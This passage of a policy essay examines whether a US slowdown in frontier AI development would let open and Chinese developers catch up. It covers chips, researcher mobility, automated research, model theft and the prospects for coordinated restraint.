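A slowdown could change r by shifting resources as well as by removing the leaders' help, which is the only effect many forecasts include. American chips would mostly stay where they are, since the closed laboratories could use them to serve customers and export controls restrict their sale to China. If those controls failed during a slowdown, which Parrack lists as another objection, r could rise quickly. Multiplying a Chinese laboratory's compute by 3.5 would bring it level with its American counterpart and, by Parrack's rule, nearly double its research speed.

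Researchers can move more easily than chips. A researcher who wanted to keep working on stronger models could leave a restricted laboratory for an unrestricted one, taking years of knowledge about which experiments had failed. If an American rule also covered open developers, the remaining employers would be mainly foreign, and many researchers would not move to a city such as Beijing for work. Investors could switch to open developers sooner than researchers could, but they would have less reason to fund open weights once an open developer led the field.

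### Automated research and private leads

If AI speeds up research, the same lead in months could become a much larger gap in ability. A four-month lead equals 4.7 points when the frontier moves at 14 points a year and 9.3 when it moves at 28. If the leaders stopped only after such an acceleration, open developers would have further to go. Their progress would start slowly but speed up as their own models became able to do the same research. The catch-up model holds r constant, so it would overestimate how long open developers take to catch up.

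The strength of this acceleration is uncertain. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less clarity about how much that would speed up capabilities. Lifland and colleagues' rule on older models does little harm if the sceptics are right, since limiting AI's role in research matters only if that role is large.

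Theft could also end a private lead. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that security start-ups have broken into leading laboratories within hours, and argues that a state could steal an automated researcher and erase the American lead at the worst moment. Lifland and colleagues and Parrack make related arguments for slowing down while security improves. In the catch-up model, theft immediately sets G to zero. A smaller, secure lead could therefore be worth more than a larger one that is vulnerable to theft, provided the laboratories use the slowdown to improve their security.

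### Whether open developers would hold back

Open developers might slow down by choice. Lifland and colleagues think China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to develop safely. Moonshot has already removed some hacking skills from K3.1 Pro, though this limited only one dangerous ability.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a different reason to expect restraint. It claims that Chinese planners accept being one to two years behind in models and hope to win through applications such as robots and drones, because they don't really believe in superintelligence. If so, they might not fund an expensive attempt to lead in models. But they would also see little reason to agree to a limit meant to prevent something they don't expect. The claim is about the state's strategy, and Moonshot's investors may want something else.

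Voluntary restraint would have to be almost universal. If each of 12 open developers were 80% likely to hold back and decided independently, the chance that all of them would hold back would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. But Beijing has authority over most of the strongest ones and could restrain them together, so their decisions are not independent. The United States and China have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions in a note to his November essay. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the two governments' existing talks to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.
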